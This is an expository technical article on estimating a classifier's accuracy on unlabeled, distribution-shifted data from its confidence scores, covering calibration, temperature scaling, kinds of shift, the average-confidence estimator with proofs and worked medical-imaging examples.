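# Confidence-Based Estimators of Classifier Accuracy under Distribution Shift

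## Predicting a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on held-out examples whose correct classes (labels) they know. This measurement applies to new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. When the new data come from a different distribution and have no labels, the developers need another way to estimate accuracy. Most classifiers give each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1, and confidence-based estimators use the scores on the new data to estimate accuracy. The simplest method is to take the mean of the scores.

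*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, includes an example from pathology. A neural network takes a small square of a scanned lymph node slide and outputs whether the square contains tumor. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) counts 302,436 such patches from three hospitals in the training set and 85,054 from another hospital in the test set. The networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. Half the patches in each set contain tumor, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across repeated training runs, so someone who knew the benchmark average would still not know their own network's accuracy there.

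Koh and colleagues could compute the 70.3% because pathologists had annotated the new hospital's slides. A hospital that has just installed the software usually has slides but no annotations, so its target data are unlabeled. The developer has labeled source data, which come from the distribution used to build the model. The hospital wants to know the accuracy of the unchanged classifier on the target data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) define the task this way in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* and distinguish it from adapting the classifier to the target distribution.

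Labeling some target data is better than estimating accuracy without labels when labeling is cheap, but it is often expensive or slow. A model that predicts tomorrow's stock prices gets its labels in a day, but *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek et al., 2024) points out that in many other uses the labels come long after the predictions or never. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for magnetic resonance imaging, where a local hospital may use a different acquisition protocol and have no expert to annotate the scans.

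Another alternative is to monitor the inputs and raise an alarm when they stop resembling the source data. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) note in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that such an alarm gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in performance. Irrelevant changes can also set it off. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm for all six alterations, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

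### Confidence and calibration

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that largest value is the confidence. For example, with three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67.

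The formula does not guarantee that a prediction with confidence 0.67 has a 67% chance of being correct. Checking this requires collecting many predictions on labeled examples with about the same confidence and counting the correct ones. The calibration curve gives the share of correct predictions at each confidence level p. A classifier is fully calibrated if this share equals p at every level. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A plot of the curve is called a reliability diagram, and for a fully calibrated classifier it follows the diagonal. The classifier is overconfident where the curve lies below the diagonal and underconfident where it lies above.

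With finitely many predictions hardly any two share exactly the same confidence, so in practice one groups them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins, each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. The table shows a worked example with invented figures for 1,000 predictions from a two-class model, whose confidence is always at least 0.5.

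| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 105 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 195 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 360 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
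| All | 1,000 | 785 | 0.837 | 0.785 | | 0.062 |

The ECE is 0.062. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole dataset, is 0.837 − 0.785 = 0.052. It is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the first bin offsets some of the overconfidence in other bins. A zero gap is called calibration-in-the-large, and it is weaker than full calibration because individual bins can still be badly miscalibrated.

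The ECE depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kivimäki and colleagues prefer 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions, which makes the ECE less sensitive to the number of bins. With either method, errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel out, so the ECE doesn't reflect them.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that most of the networks they tested were miscalibrated, typically with an ECE between 4 and 10%, even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. One of the worst was a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its ECE was 16.5%, and its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. An old five-layer network made more mistakes on the same photographs but had an ECE of only 4.9%, so high accuracy is not evidence of good calibration.

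### Temperature scaling

The most common correction divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. In the three-class example, T = 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. As T grows, the confidence approaches 1/K, the value it would have if all K classes were equally probable.

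Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class. It divides the logits by a positive number, which preserves their order, and the softmax gives a larger probability to a larger logit. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and only the reported probabilities change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes a prediction. They trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

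To choose T, one minimizes the average of −log p over labeled source data held out from training, where p is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the true label. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in 1/T, which makes the search easy, and that it has a single minimum as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on these data. If it makes none, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence becomes 1. With a small calibration set, this could easily happen by luck, and the correction would then make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro also describe choosing T so that mean confidence matches accuracy on the calibration data. This is closer to the purpose of accuracy estimation, and Li and colleagues treat such matching as the common objective behind several confidence-based estimators.

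Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, but Guo and colleagues report that it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. It cannot correct every calibration curve, though. A higher temperature lowers all confidences, so in the table above it would improve calibration in the top three bins and worsen it in the lowest, where confidence is already too low. A more serious limit for estimating accuracy under distribution shift is that the method fits the temperature on source data. Guo and colleagues assume that calibration and test data come from the same distribution, which is false under shift.

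### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of an input x and its label y can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y). Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. Suppose a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure is trained at one hospital and used at another with older patients. This is covariate shift if patients with the same age and blood pressure have the same risk at both hospitals.

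Label shift is a change in the class proportions p(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, tuberculosis may be five times as common at a referral center as at the clinic that supplied the training data, although X-rays of tuberculosis look the same in both places, as do X-rays of healthy lungs. A given ambiguous X-ray is then more likely to come from a patient with tuberculosis at the referral center, so label shift generally changes p(y|x) as well.

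The label for a given input can also change directly, which Kivimäki and colleagues call concept shift. If one hospital's pathologists mark a few isolated tumor cells as positive and another's do not, the same patch gets a different label at each hospital.

Real moves between hospitals tend to combine these kinds of shift. Badea and colleagues list site, acquisition, prevalence and annotation among the differences to which chest radiography is sensitive. The pathology example is also hard to classify. Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that slide staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets. A change of stain resembles covariate shift because it does not turn healthy tissue into tumor, but it may not meet the definition that Garg and colleagues use, which also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data. A new stain may produce images that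 never occurred there, and the source labels then give no direct evidence about p(y|x) for those images.

### Why every estimator needs an assumption

The kind of shift matters because the available data can be consistent with several kinds that imply different accuracies. In an invented example, a classifier predicts disease whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the source data, half of the 1,000 patients have a shadow, and the classifier is right for 80% of all patients. At the new hospital, only a quarter of patients have a shadow, and nobody knows which patients have the disease.

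| Per 1,000 patients | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | No shadow, ill | No shadow, healthy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 450 | 50 | 150 | 350 | 80% |
| Target, if covariate shift | 225 | 25 | 225 | 525 | 75% |
| Target, if label shift | 150 | 100 | 50 | 700 | 85% |

In the second row, the risk of disease with and without a shadow is the same as in the source data, 90% and 30%. In the third row, shadows are as frequent among the ill (75%) and the healthy (12.5%) as in the source data, but the disease is rarer. Both rows are consistent with everything the hospital can observe, which is the full source table and 250 shadows per 1,000 target patients. But accuracy is five points lower than in the source data in the second row and five points higher in the third. More unlabeled X-rays would not show which row is correct. If p(y|x) may change freely, any accuracy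 from 0 to 100% is possible.

Garg and colleagues prove a general condition for when the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable, meaning that the available information allows only one value. It is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs, uniquely determine p(y|x) on the target data. If p(y|x) is known, the accuracy of any classifier follows directly. For the other direction, suppose two versions of p(y|x) remain possible in a two-class problem. Take a classifier that, wherever the versions disagree, predicts the class that is likelier under the second version than under the first. Its accuracy is higher under the second version, but the available information is consistent with both. A particular classifier may have the same accuracy under both versions, but this cannot be assumed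 in general.

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine p(y|x) in the target data, given some regularity conditions, and the accuracy can then in principle be recovered by reweighting the labeled source data. However, *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that shift types are generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. A method that outputs a single number for the new hospital therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated. A fairly small set of target labels removes the need for such an assumption. If the true accuracy is 80%, a random sample of 400 labeled target cases gives an estimate with a standard error of two percentage points, whatever the shift.

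### Test data and the error measure

No estimator can work for all shifts, so how well one performs depends on the shifts in the test data. Researchers test an estimator on datasets with known labels, hiding the target labels from it and then comparing its estimate with the classifier's true accuracy. Most of the image datasets derive from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes in its standard version, or from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small photographs.

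- Synthetic corruptions: ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs, in the design of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), and CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for CIFAR-10.
- Re-collected or redrawn images: ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs from a repetition of ImageNet's collection process, and ImageNet-Sketch of drawings of the same classes.
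- Unseen subpopulations: BREEDS merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests on subgroups absent from training, as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds meets others.
- Field data: WILDS gathers ten datasets in which the shift arose in use, between hospitals, camera traps, countries or users.

Corruptions are convenient because researchers can increase their severity step by step, but Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts may not transfer to shifts in real deployments. Their own collection, WILDS, includes only datasets on which standard models lost a good deal of performance. Good estimates on WILDS therefore show that a method can track some large drops in accuracy under real shifts, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves when a shift is harmless.

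The usual score for an estimator is its mean absolute estimation error (MAE), the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy over the test sets, in percentage points. If the true accuracies on three test sets are 70, 85 and 60% and the estimates are 78, 83 and 65%, the errors are 8, 2 and 5 points and the MAE is 5. The MAE treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although in a hospital an overestimate is usually more dangerous than an underestimate of the same size. It also depends on the mix of test sets. If most of the shifts are mild, an estimator that always reports the source accuracy will have a low MAE, so the MAE is hard to interpret without knowing how much the accuracy dropped on the test sets.

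## Average confidence

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest confidence-based estimator. One runs the classifier on n unlabeled target inputs, records the confidence sᵢ of each prediction and takes the mean:

AC = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a pathology network classifies five patches from a new hospital with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their average is 3.95 / 5, so the estimated accuracy is 79%. If each confidence is the true probability that the prediction is correct, this is the expected accuracy on the five patches. The actual accuracy must be a multiple of 20%, so it will differ from the estimate.

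AC has nothing to tune, and it needs labels only if the developers calibrate the classifier first. With K classes, the AC estimate can't fall below 1/K, because the largest softmax probability is always at least 1/K. For a two-class model, the estimate is therefore at least 50%, even when the model does worse than guessing.

### Origins and use as a baseline

The idea is older than neural network confidence scores. Fukunaga and Kessell (1973), in *Nonparametric Bayes error estimation using unclassified samples*, used a labeled sample to estimate the risk of error at each point of an unlabeled test set and averaged the risks. Statistical software later adopted the method. SAS's *The DISCRIM Procedure*, the manual for a classification routine, estimates the total error rate as one minus the average of the largest class probabilities, which is AC written as an error rate, and notes that this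 estimate does not require the true classes. This early work aimed to estimate error more precisely and was not concerned with distribution shift.

Papers on neural networks usually trace AC to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used the same score for a different task. Hendrycks and Gimpel ranked inputs by their largest softmax probability to flag individual inputs that a network had probably misclassified or that came from another distribution. On CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time.

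But Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the score as a probability of being correct. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so AC would estimate 91% accuracy on images that contain no digit. They also noted that wrong predictions on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 66%, but this is weaker evidence because a calibrated classifier can also be confident in its wrong predictions. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 80%, a fifth of its predictions would be wrong, and each of those would have a confidence of 80%.

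In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used average confidence directly as an estimate of accuracy on unlabeled data. They tested it on twelve kinds of ImageNet network as a baseline for more elaborate methods. The table compares the estimate's mean absolute error with the error from assuming that accuracy has not changed.

| Target data | Error of AC (points) | Error if accuracy is assumed unchanged (points) |
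| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural shifts, such as new photographs and drawings | 9.2 | 23 |
| Synthetic corruptions | 7.6 | 33 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs collected to defeat ImageNet classifiers | 47.6 | 87 |

On the natural shifts, AC also did better than most of the regression models that Guillory and colleagues had trained to predict accuracy from the distance between source and target data. Its error was under 5 points on some sets of ordinary photographs and video frames, and much larger on drawings and artistic renditions. AC thus predicts much of the drop in accuracy in most cases, but an average error of 9 points is too large for many uses, and on ImageNet-A the estimate is useless.

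AC has been the standard point of comparison since then. Garg and colleagues divide the errors of all estimators by AC's error to put them on one scale. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) still call AC one of the most fundamental and widely used approaches. They explain that it usually overestimates performance because networks tend to become overconfident on shifted data.

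### Unbiasedness and consistency

For years, papers compared new methods with AC without explaining why mean confidence should estimate accuracy. Guillory and colleagues stated in one line that mean confidence equals accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model. Kivimäki and colleagues proved this and studied how the estimate behaves in finite samples.

Draw one input at random from the target distribution. Let S be the confidence of the classifier's prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on the target distribution is a = P(C = 1). The assumption is that the classifier is fully calibrated on the target distribution:

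P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every confidence level s

We write p(s) for the density of confidence over all target predictions and p(s | C = 1) for its density over the correct ones. The proof that expected confidence equals a has three steps.

1. Bayes' rule gives P(C = 1 | S = s) = a · p(s | C = 1) / p(s).
2. By the calibration assumption the left side is s. Substituting it and multiplying by p(s) gives s · p(s) = a · p(s | C = 1). Both sides measure the predictions that have confidence s and are correct. The left side takes all predictions at that level and keeps the share s that is correct, while the right side takes all correct predictions and keeps those at that level.
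3. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 adds up all the confidence levels. On the left, the integral of s · p(s) is the expected confidence E[S]. On the right, a density integrates to 1, which leaves a. Therefore E[S] = a.

AC is the mean of n such confidences. Each confidence has expected value a, so their mean does too. AC is therefore an unbiased estimator, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many batches from the target distribution, though a single batch can still give a poor estimate.

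An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. To show this for AC, Kivimäki and colleagues bound its variance. If the inputs are independent draws, the variance of the mean is Var(S)/n. Because S lies between 0 and 1, S² is never larger than S, so E[S²] is at most E[S] = a. It follows that

Var(S) = E[S²] − a² ≤ a − a² = a(1 − a) ≤ 1/4

The last step holds because a(1 − a) is largest at a = 1/2. The variance of AC is therefore at most 1/(4n), which goes to zero as n grows. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, then implies that the chance that AC differs from a by ε or more is at most 1/(4nε²). With 10,000 target inputs, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is at most 1%, and the real chance is far smaller.

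If the target inputs had labels, one could estimate accuracy as the fraction of correct predictions, with variance a(1 − a)/n. AC's variance is Var(S)/n, which by the same inequality is never larger. For a calibrated classifier, then, AC is at least as precise as the estimate that uses labels. This is because a label shows only whether a prediction turned out right, which is partly luck, while a calibrated confidence is the probability that it is right. Fukunaga and Kessell reported this advantage in 1973 for large labeled samples.

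*Statistical Properties of Error Estimators in Performance Assessment of Recognition Systems* (Kittler and Devijver, 1982) confirmed the lower variance for large samples, but found that an unbiased estimate for a given classifier requires an additional set of labeled examples. In present-day terms, these examples are needed to calibrate the classifier. Under distribution shift, the labeled examples come from the source distribution, but the proof requires calibration on the target distribution. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased estimate, because calibration errors at different confidence levels can offset each other.

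### The number of correct predictions in a batch

A hospital that runs the network on 500 patches may care about the accuracy on those patches as well as the long-run accuracy. Even if every confidence is exactly right, the number of correct predictions depends on chance. Each prediction is a Bernoulli trial, which is a random event with two outcomes, and its probability of success is its own confidence sᵢ. If the trials are independent, the number K of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. The more familiar binomial distribution is the special case in which all the probabilities are equal. The mean and variance are

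E[K] = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Var(K) = s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂) + … + sₙ(1 − sₙ)

Dividing the mean number of correct predictions by n gives AC again. A prediction with confidence 0.5 adds 0.25 to the variance of that number, while one with confidence 0.99 adds only about 0.01, so most of the uncertainty comes from predictions with confidence near 0.5.

The exact probability of k correct predictions is a sum over all the ways of choosing which k are correct. For 100 predictions and k = 50 there are about 10²⁹ ways, far too many to list. A simple alternative is to add the predictions one at a time. After each new prediction with confidence s, there are k correct ones if there were already k and the new one is wrong, or if there were k − 1 and the new one is right:

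new P(k) = (1 − s) · old P(k) + s · old P(k − 1)

Kivimäki and colleagues use a faster algorithm based on the Fourier transform, which also gives exact probabilities. For the five patches above, the results are:

| Correct predictions | Accuracy | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.049 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.226 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.434 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.287 |

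A central 95% interval leaves out at most 2.5% of the probability at each end. Here it runs from two to five correct predictions, or 40% to 100% accuracy, which is too wide to be useful.

With 500 patches, 100 at each of the five confidence levels, AC is still 79%. The expected number of correct predictions is 395, and the variance is 100 × 0.7475 = 74.75, which gives a standard deviation of 8.65. The distribution is now close to normal, so the 95% interval is about 395 ± 1.96 × 8.65, or 378 to 412 correct predictions (75.6% to 82.4% accuracy). If all 500 predictions had a confidence of 0.79, the variance would be 82.95 and the interval slightly wider. Traditional quality control in factories similarly assumes that every item has the same probability of failure.

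### The coverage test

A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy of the batch about 95% of the time. Kivimäki and colleagues tested this on simulated data that were calibrated by construction. They drew confidence scores from a mixture of three distributions, concentrated at high, middling and low values, then marked each prediction as correct with a probability equal to its score. The high component supplied 90% of the scores in the original data and 80% in the shifted data, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%.

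They ran 10,000 trials on each of the two datasets for windows of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 predictions. In each trial, they computed the 95% interval from the scores alone and checked whether it contained the window's actual accuracy. The Poisson binomial intervals had roughly the intended coverage at all window sizes, with and without the shift. In a related test, they moved from the original to the shifted data in steps of 5%. AC matched the true accuracy on average at every step, while assuming unchanged accuracy led to a growing overestimate.

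They compared these intervals with the bands then used in NannyML, a library for monitoring deployed models. Those bands extended 1.96 standard errors of the mean to each side of AC. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ measures the spread of outcomes in labeled reference data. The bands contained the true accuracy far more than 95% of the time, so they were much too wide.

This may seem odd, because Kivimäki and colleagues criticize the bands for ignoring a source of uncertainty, namely that AC can differ from the accuracy of the batch. The explanation lies in how the variance of a single outcome splits for a calibrated classifier:

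a(1 − a) = Var(S) + E[S(1 − S)]

Var(S) arises because some inputs are harder than others. E[S(1 − S)] is the chance that remains once the confidence is known. If a batch happens to contain many hard inputs, its accuracy falls, but its mean confidence falls too, so AC already reflects that part of the variation. Only E[S(1 − S)] separates the batch's accuracy from AC. A band based on the overall spread of correct and incorrect outcomes includes both parts. The settings of the simulation's original data imply the following values for windows of 100 predictions:

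| Difference | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC from long-run accuracy | Var(S)/n | 1.9 |
| Batch accuracy from AC | E[S(1 − S)]/n | 2.4 |
| Batch accuracy from long-run accuracy | a(1 − a)/n | 3.0 |

A 95% interval for the batch's accuracy therefore needs to extend about 4.6 points on each side of AC, but one based on the overall spread extends 5.9. The standard-error band also has the same width for every batch of a given size, whereas the Poisson binomial interval widens when a batch contains more uncertain predictions.

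The table also shows that the interval depends on which accuracy is being estimated. The Poisson binomial interval is for accuracy on the current batch. For long-run accuracy on the target distribution, the relevant variance is Var(S)/n, which one can estimate from the spread of the confidences in the batch.

### What the interval leaves out

The simulation generated the outcomes from the scores, so the coverage test could not reveal a failure of calibration. It confirms only that the intervals are right when the scores are calibrated. On real data, the interval still accounts only for random variation, so it can be narrow around a wrong value.

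Suppose the classifier in the 500-patch example is overconfident by three percentage points at every confidence level, so its long-run accuracy is 76% while AC is 79%. The interval from 75.6% to 82.4% then contains the batch's true accuracy only about 60% of the time. With 5,000 patches in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 77.9% and 80.1% and contains the true accuracy less than 0.1% of the time, because more unlabeled data reduce the chance error but not the overconfidence.

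The error can be much larger than this. In another experiment, Kivimäki and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which can only separate two classes with a straight line, on simulated data in which one class was concentrated in a ring and the other lay inside and outside it. After calibration, the model's calibration error on source data was 0.1%. They then raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60%, a pure covariate shift. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, and AC's estimates for batches of 500 were off by 26.8 points on average. A 95% Poisson binomial interval for 500 predictions extends at most about 4.4 points to each side, even if every confidence is 0.5. The model fit the data poorly, and more flexible models in the same experiment had errors of one or two points. But a user could not have detected the problem from the calibration error on source data or the width of the interval.

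Kivimäki and colleagues name two further omissions. The labels used for training and calibration may be wrong, for example when a pathologist overlooks a tumor. The formula also treats each confidence as an exact probability, although a calibration method fitted on a few hundred examples only estimates that probability.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. A network that misreads one patch because of a badly stained slide will probably misread other patches from the same slide, so the number of correct predictions varies more from batch to batch than the formula predicts. AC remains unbiased if the confidences are calibrated, but the interval is too narrow. For example, 500 patches from five slides can contain much less information than 500 patches from 500 slides.

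## How much calibration an unbiased estimate needs

Full calibration on the target distribution makes AC unbiased, but it isn't required. For a single target distribution, calibration-in-the-large is necessary and sufficient. The requirement is much stronger if the estimate must be unbiased for many possible target distributions.

### The bias of average confidence

As before, S is the confidence of a prediction, and C is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write E_t for an average over the target distribution, so that the target accuracy is a_t = E_t[C]. The expected value of AC is E_t[S]. Therefore

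bias of AC = E_t[S] − a_t

For any classifier and any shift, the bias of AC equals the confidence gap on the target distribution. AC is therefore unbiased if and only if the gap is zero, which is the definition of calibration-in-the-large. This identity mostly restates definitions, and it can't be used to check whether the gap is zero, because computing the gap requires the unknown target accuracy.

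The gap can be split by confidence level. Let P_t(v) be the share of target predictions with confidence v, and let c_t(v) be the target calibration curve, meaning the share of those predictions that are correct. Then

E_t[S] − a_t = Σᵥ P_t(v) · (v − c_t(v))

The ECE on the target data sums the absolute values of the same terms. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so the absolute bias of AC is at most the target ECE. Białek and colleagues prove this bound for two-class models, both for accuracy and for any other metric that averages a score between 0 and 1 over individual predictions.

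The size of the bias equals the ECE when the errors at all confidence levels have the same sign, but it can be much smaller when the signs differ. Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions with confidence 0.6, of which 70% are correct, and half with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are correct. Each level is off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. But mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so AC is unbiased. A low ECE on the target distribution therefore guarantees a small bias, but the bias can also be small when the ECE is high.

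### Four levels of calibration

Research on clinical risk models, which predict a patient's risk of a disease or other event, distinguishes more levels of calibration than the machine learning literature usually does. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, describe four levels, each implying the ones before it. The table restates them for confidence, where the event is that the prediction is correct.

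| Level | Requirement for a risk model | Counterpart for confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Mean predicted risk equals the share of patients with the event | Calibration-in-the-large |
| Weak | In addition, the risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate | The same for confidences |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, that share has the event | Full calibration |
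| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of predictor values | The confidence is the true probability of a correct prediction for every input |

To check weak calibration, researchers fit a logistic regression of the event on the log-odds of the predicted risk. The intercept should be 0 and the slope 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. In one of their simulations, four predictors with three values each defined 81 kinds of patient. They fitted a model of the correct mathematical form on 10,000 patients and validated it on 10,000 others. The event rates for individual kinds of patient still deviated from the predicted risks, and the agreement became nearly perfect only when each group had 10 million patients. Hardly any two images are identical, so for image classifiers one cannot even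 check strong calibration by counting outcomes for each distinct input.

A risk model can have good mean calibration, with a mean predicted risk equal to the event rate, even when its mean confidence differs from its accuracy. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 0.9 and a true risk of 0.8, while the other half have a predicted risk of 0.1 and a true risk of 0.2. The mean predicted risk and the event rate are both 0.5. But the model predicts "ill" for the first half and "healthy" for the second, both with confidence 0.9, and only 80% of its predictions are correct, so AC overestimates accuracy by 10 points. If the predicted risk for the lower-risk half were 0.3 instead, the mean predicted risk would be 10 points too high, but the mean confidence would be 0.8 and AC would be exact. So a clinical study that reports good mean calibration doesn't establish that AC will work.

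Calibration-in-the-large is enough to estimate accuracy on one dataset, but a hospital may also want separate figures for each scanner or age group. AC then needs a zero gap in every such group. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that, for two-class models, a method that predicts accuracy perfectly on every subset of the target data would also provide perfect calibration there, and vice versa, so the two problems are equally hard. Accuracy prediction gives calibration because all inputs with the same score get the same predicted class. The accuracy on that subset therefore determines its share of positive cases, which is the calibrated score.

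### Why calibration on source data does not carry over

Developers can easily achieve calibration-in-the-large on source data by choosing a suitable temperature, and clinical risk models usually have it without adjustment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that the average predicted risk matches the event rate in the population used to develop the model, but often fails to match it elsewhere. In one of their examples, a model for obstructive coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers overestimated the risk for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, although the disease was more common there (44% against 31%). Its risks were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. In *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, mean predicted risk similarly often differed from observed risk in databases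 not used in development, except for one way of combining models.

This can happen even if the accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. In the following table for the classifier with confidences 0.6 and 0.9, only the shares of the two levels change.

| Share of predictions at confidence 0.6 | AC | Accuracy | Bias of AC (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 84% | 78% | +6 |
| 50% (source) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
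| 80% | 66% | 72% | −6 |

On the source data, underconfidence at 0.6 exactly offsets overconfidence at 0.9. With any other mix of the two confidence levels, the two errors no longer cancel. AC still changes in the same direction as accuracy, but by three times as much, because the two levels differ by 30 points in confidence and only 10 points in accuracy.

Full calibration on the source data would have prevented this error, but there is another that it cannot prevent. Let c_s(v) be the source calibration curve. Since the target accuracy is a_t = E_t[c_t(S)], adding and subtracting c_s(S) splits the bias in two:

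bias of AC = E_t[S − c_s(S)] + E_t[c_s(S) − c_t(S)]

The first expectation is the source miscalibration, weighted by how often each confidence occurs in the target data. The second is the average drop in the calibration curve from source to target. (The split requires that every confidence level in the target data also occurs in the source data.)

In the example the curve does not change, so the bias of −6 points comes entirely from source miscalibration. If the developers replace each confidence with the source accuracy at that level, 0.6 becomes 0.7 and 0.9 becomes 0.8. With 80% of the predictions at the lower level, AC is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72, which matches the target accuracy. In general, this replacement turns AC into E_t[c_s(S)], whose bias equals the drop in the curve.

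Removing the source miscalibration can therefore increase the bias if the miscalibration was offsetting a drop in the curve. If a classifier is underconfident by three points at every level on source data and the curve drops by five points under shift, AC overestimates accuracy by two points before recalibration and by five points after it. This could help explain a disagreement that Kivimäki and colleagues point out. Guillory and colleagues found that AC did better without temperature scaling, while Garg and colleagues found that calibration improved the estimates, including AC's, in almost all their tests.

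A drop in the calibration curve can be far larger than any miscalibration on source data. In the ring experiment by Kivimäki and colleagues, AC was off by 26.8 points although the calibration error on source data was only 0.1%. The shift tripled the share of hard inputs, so a given confidence level could become at most three times as common. Source miscalibration, reweighted for the shift, was therefore at most about 0.3 points, and almost all of the error came from the change in the calibration curve.

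### How covariate shift changes the calibration curve

Covariate shift can change the calibration curve. The curve's value at level v is the average of q(x), the probability that the classifier's prediction for input x is correct, over all inputs with confidence v. Covariate shift does not change q(x), because it does not change the probability of each label given the input, but it does change how common the different inputs are within that average.

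Suppose a pathology network gives confidence 0.9 to patches from two scanners. Half come from a new scanner, on which the network is always right, and half from an old one, on which it is right 80% of the time. Overall, 90% of the predictions are correct, so the network is calibrated at this confidence level. If the network is then used at a hospital that has only the old scanner, its confidence is still 0.9 and AC still estimates 90% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 80%.

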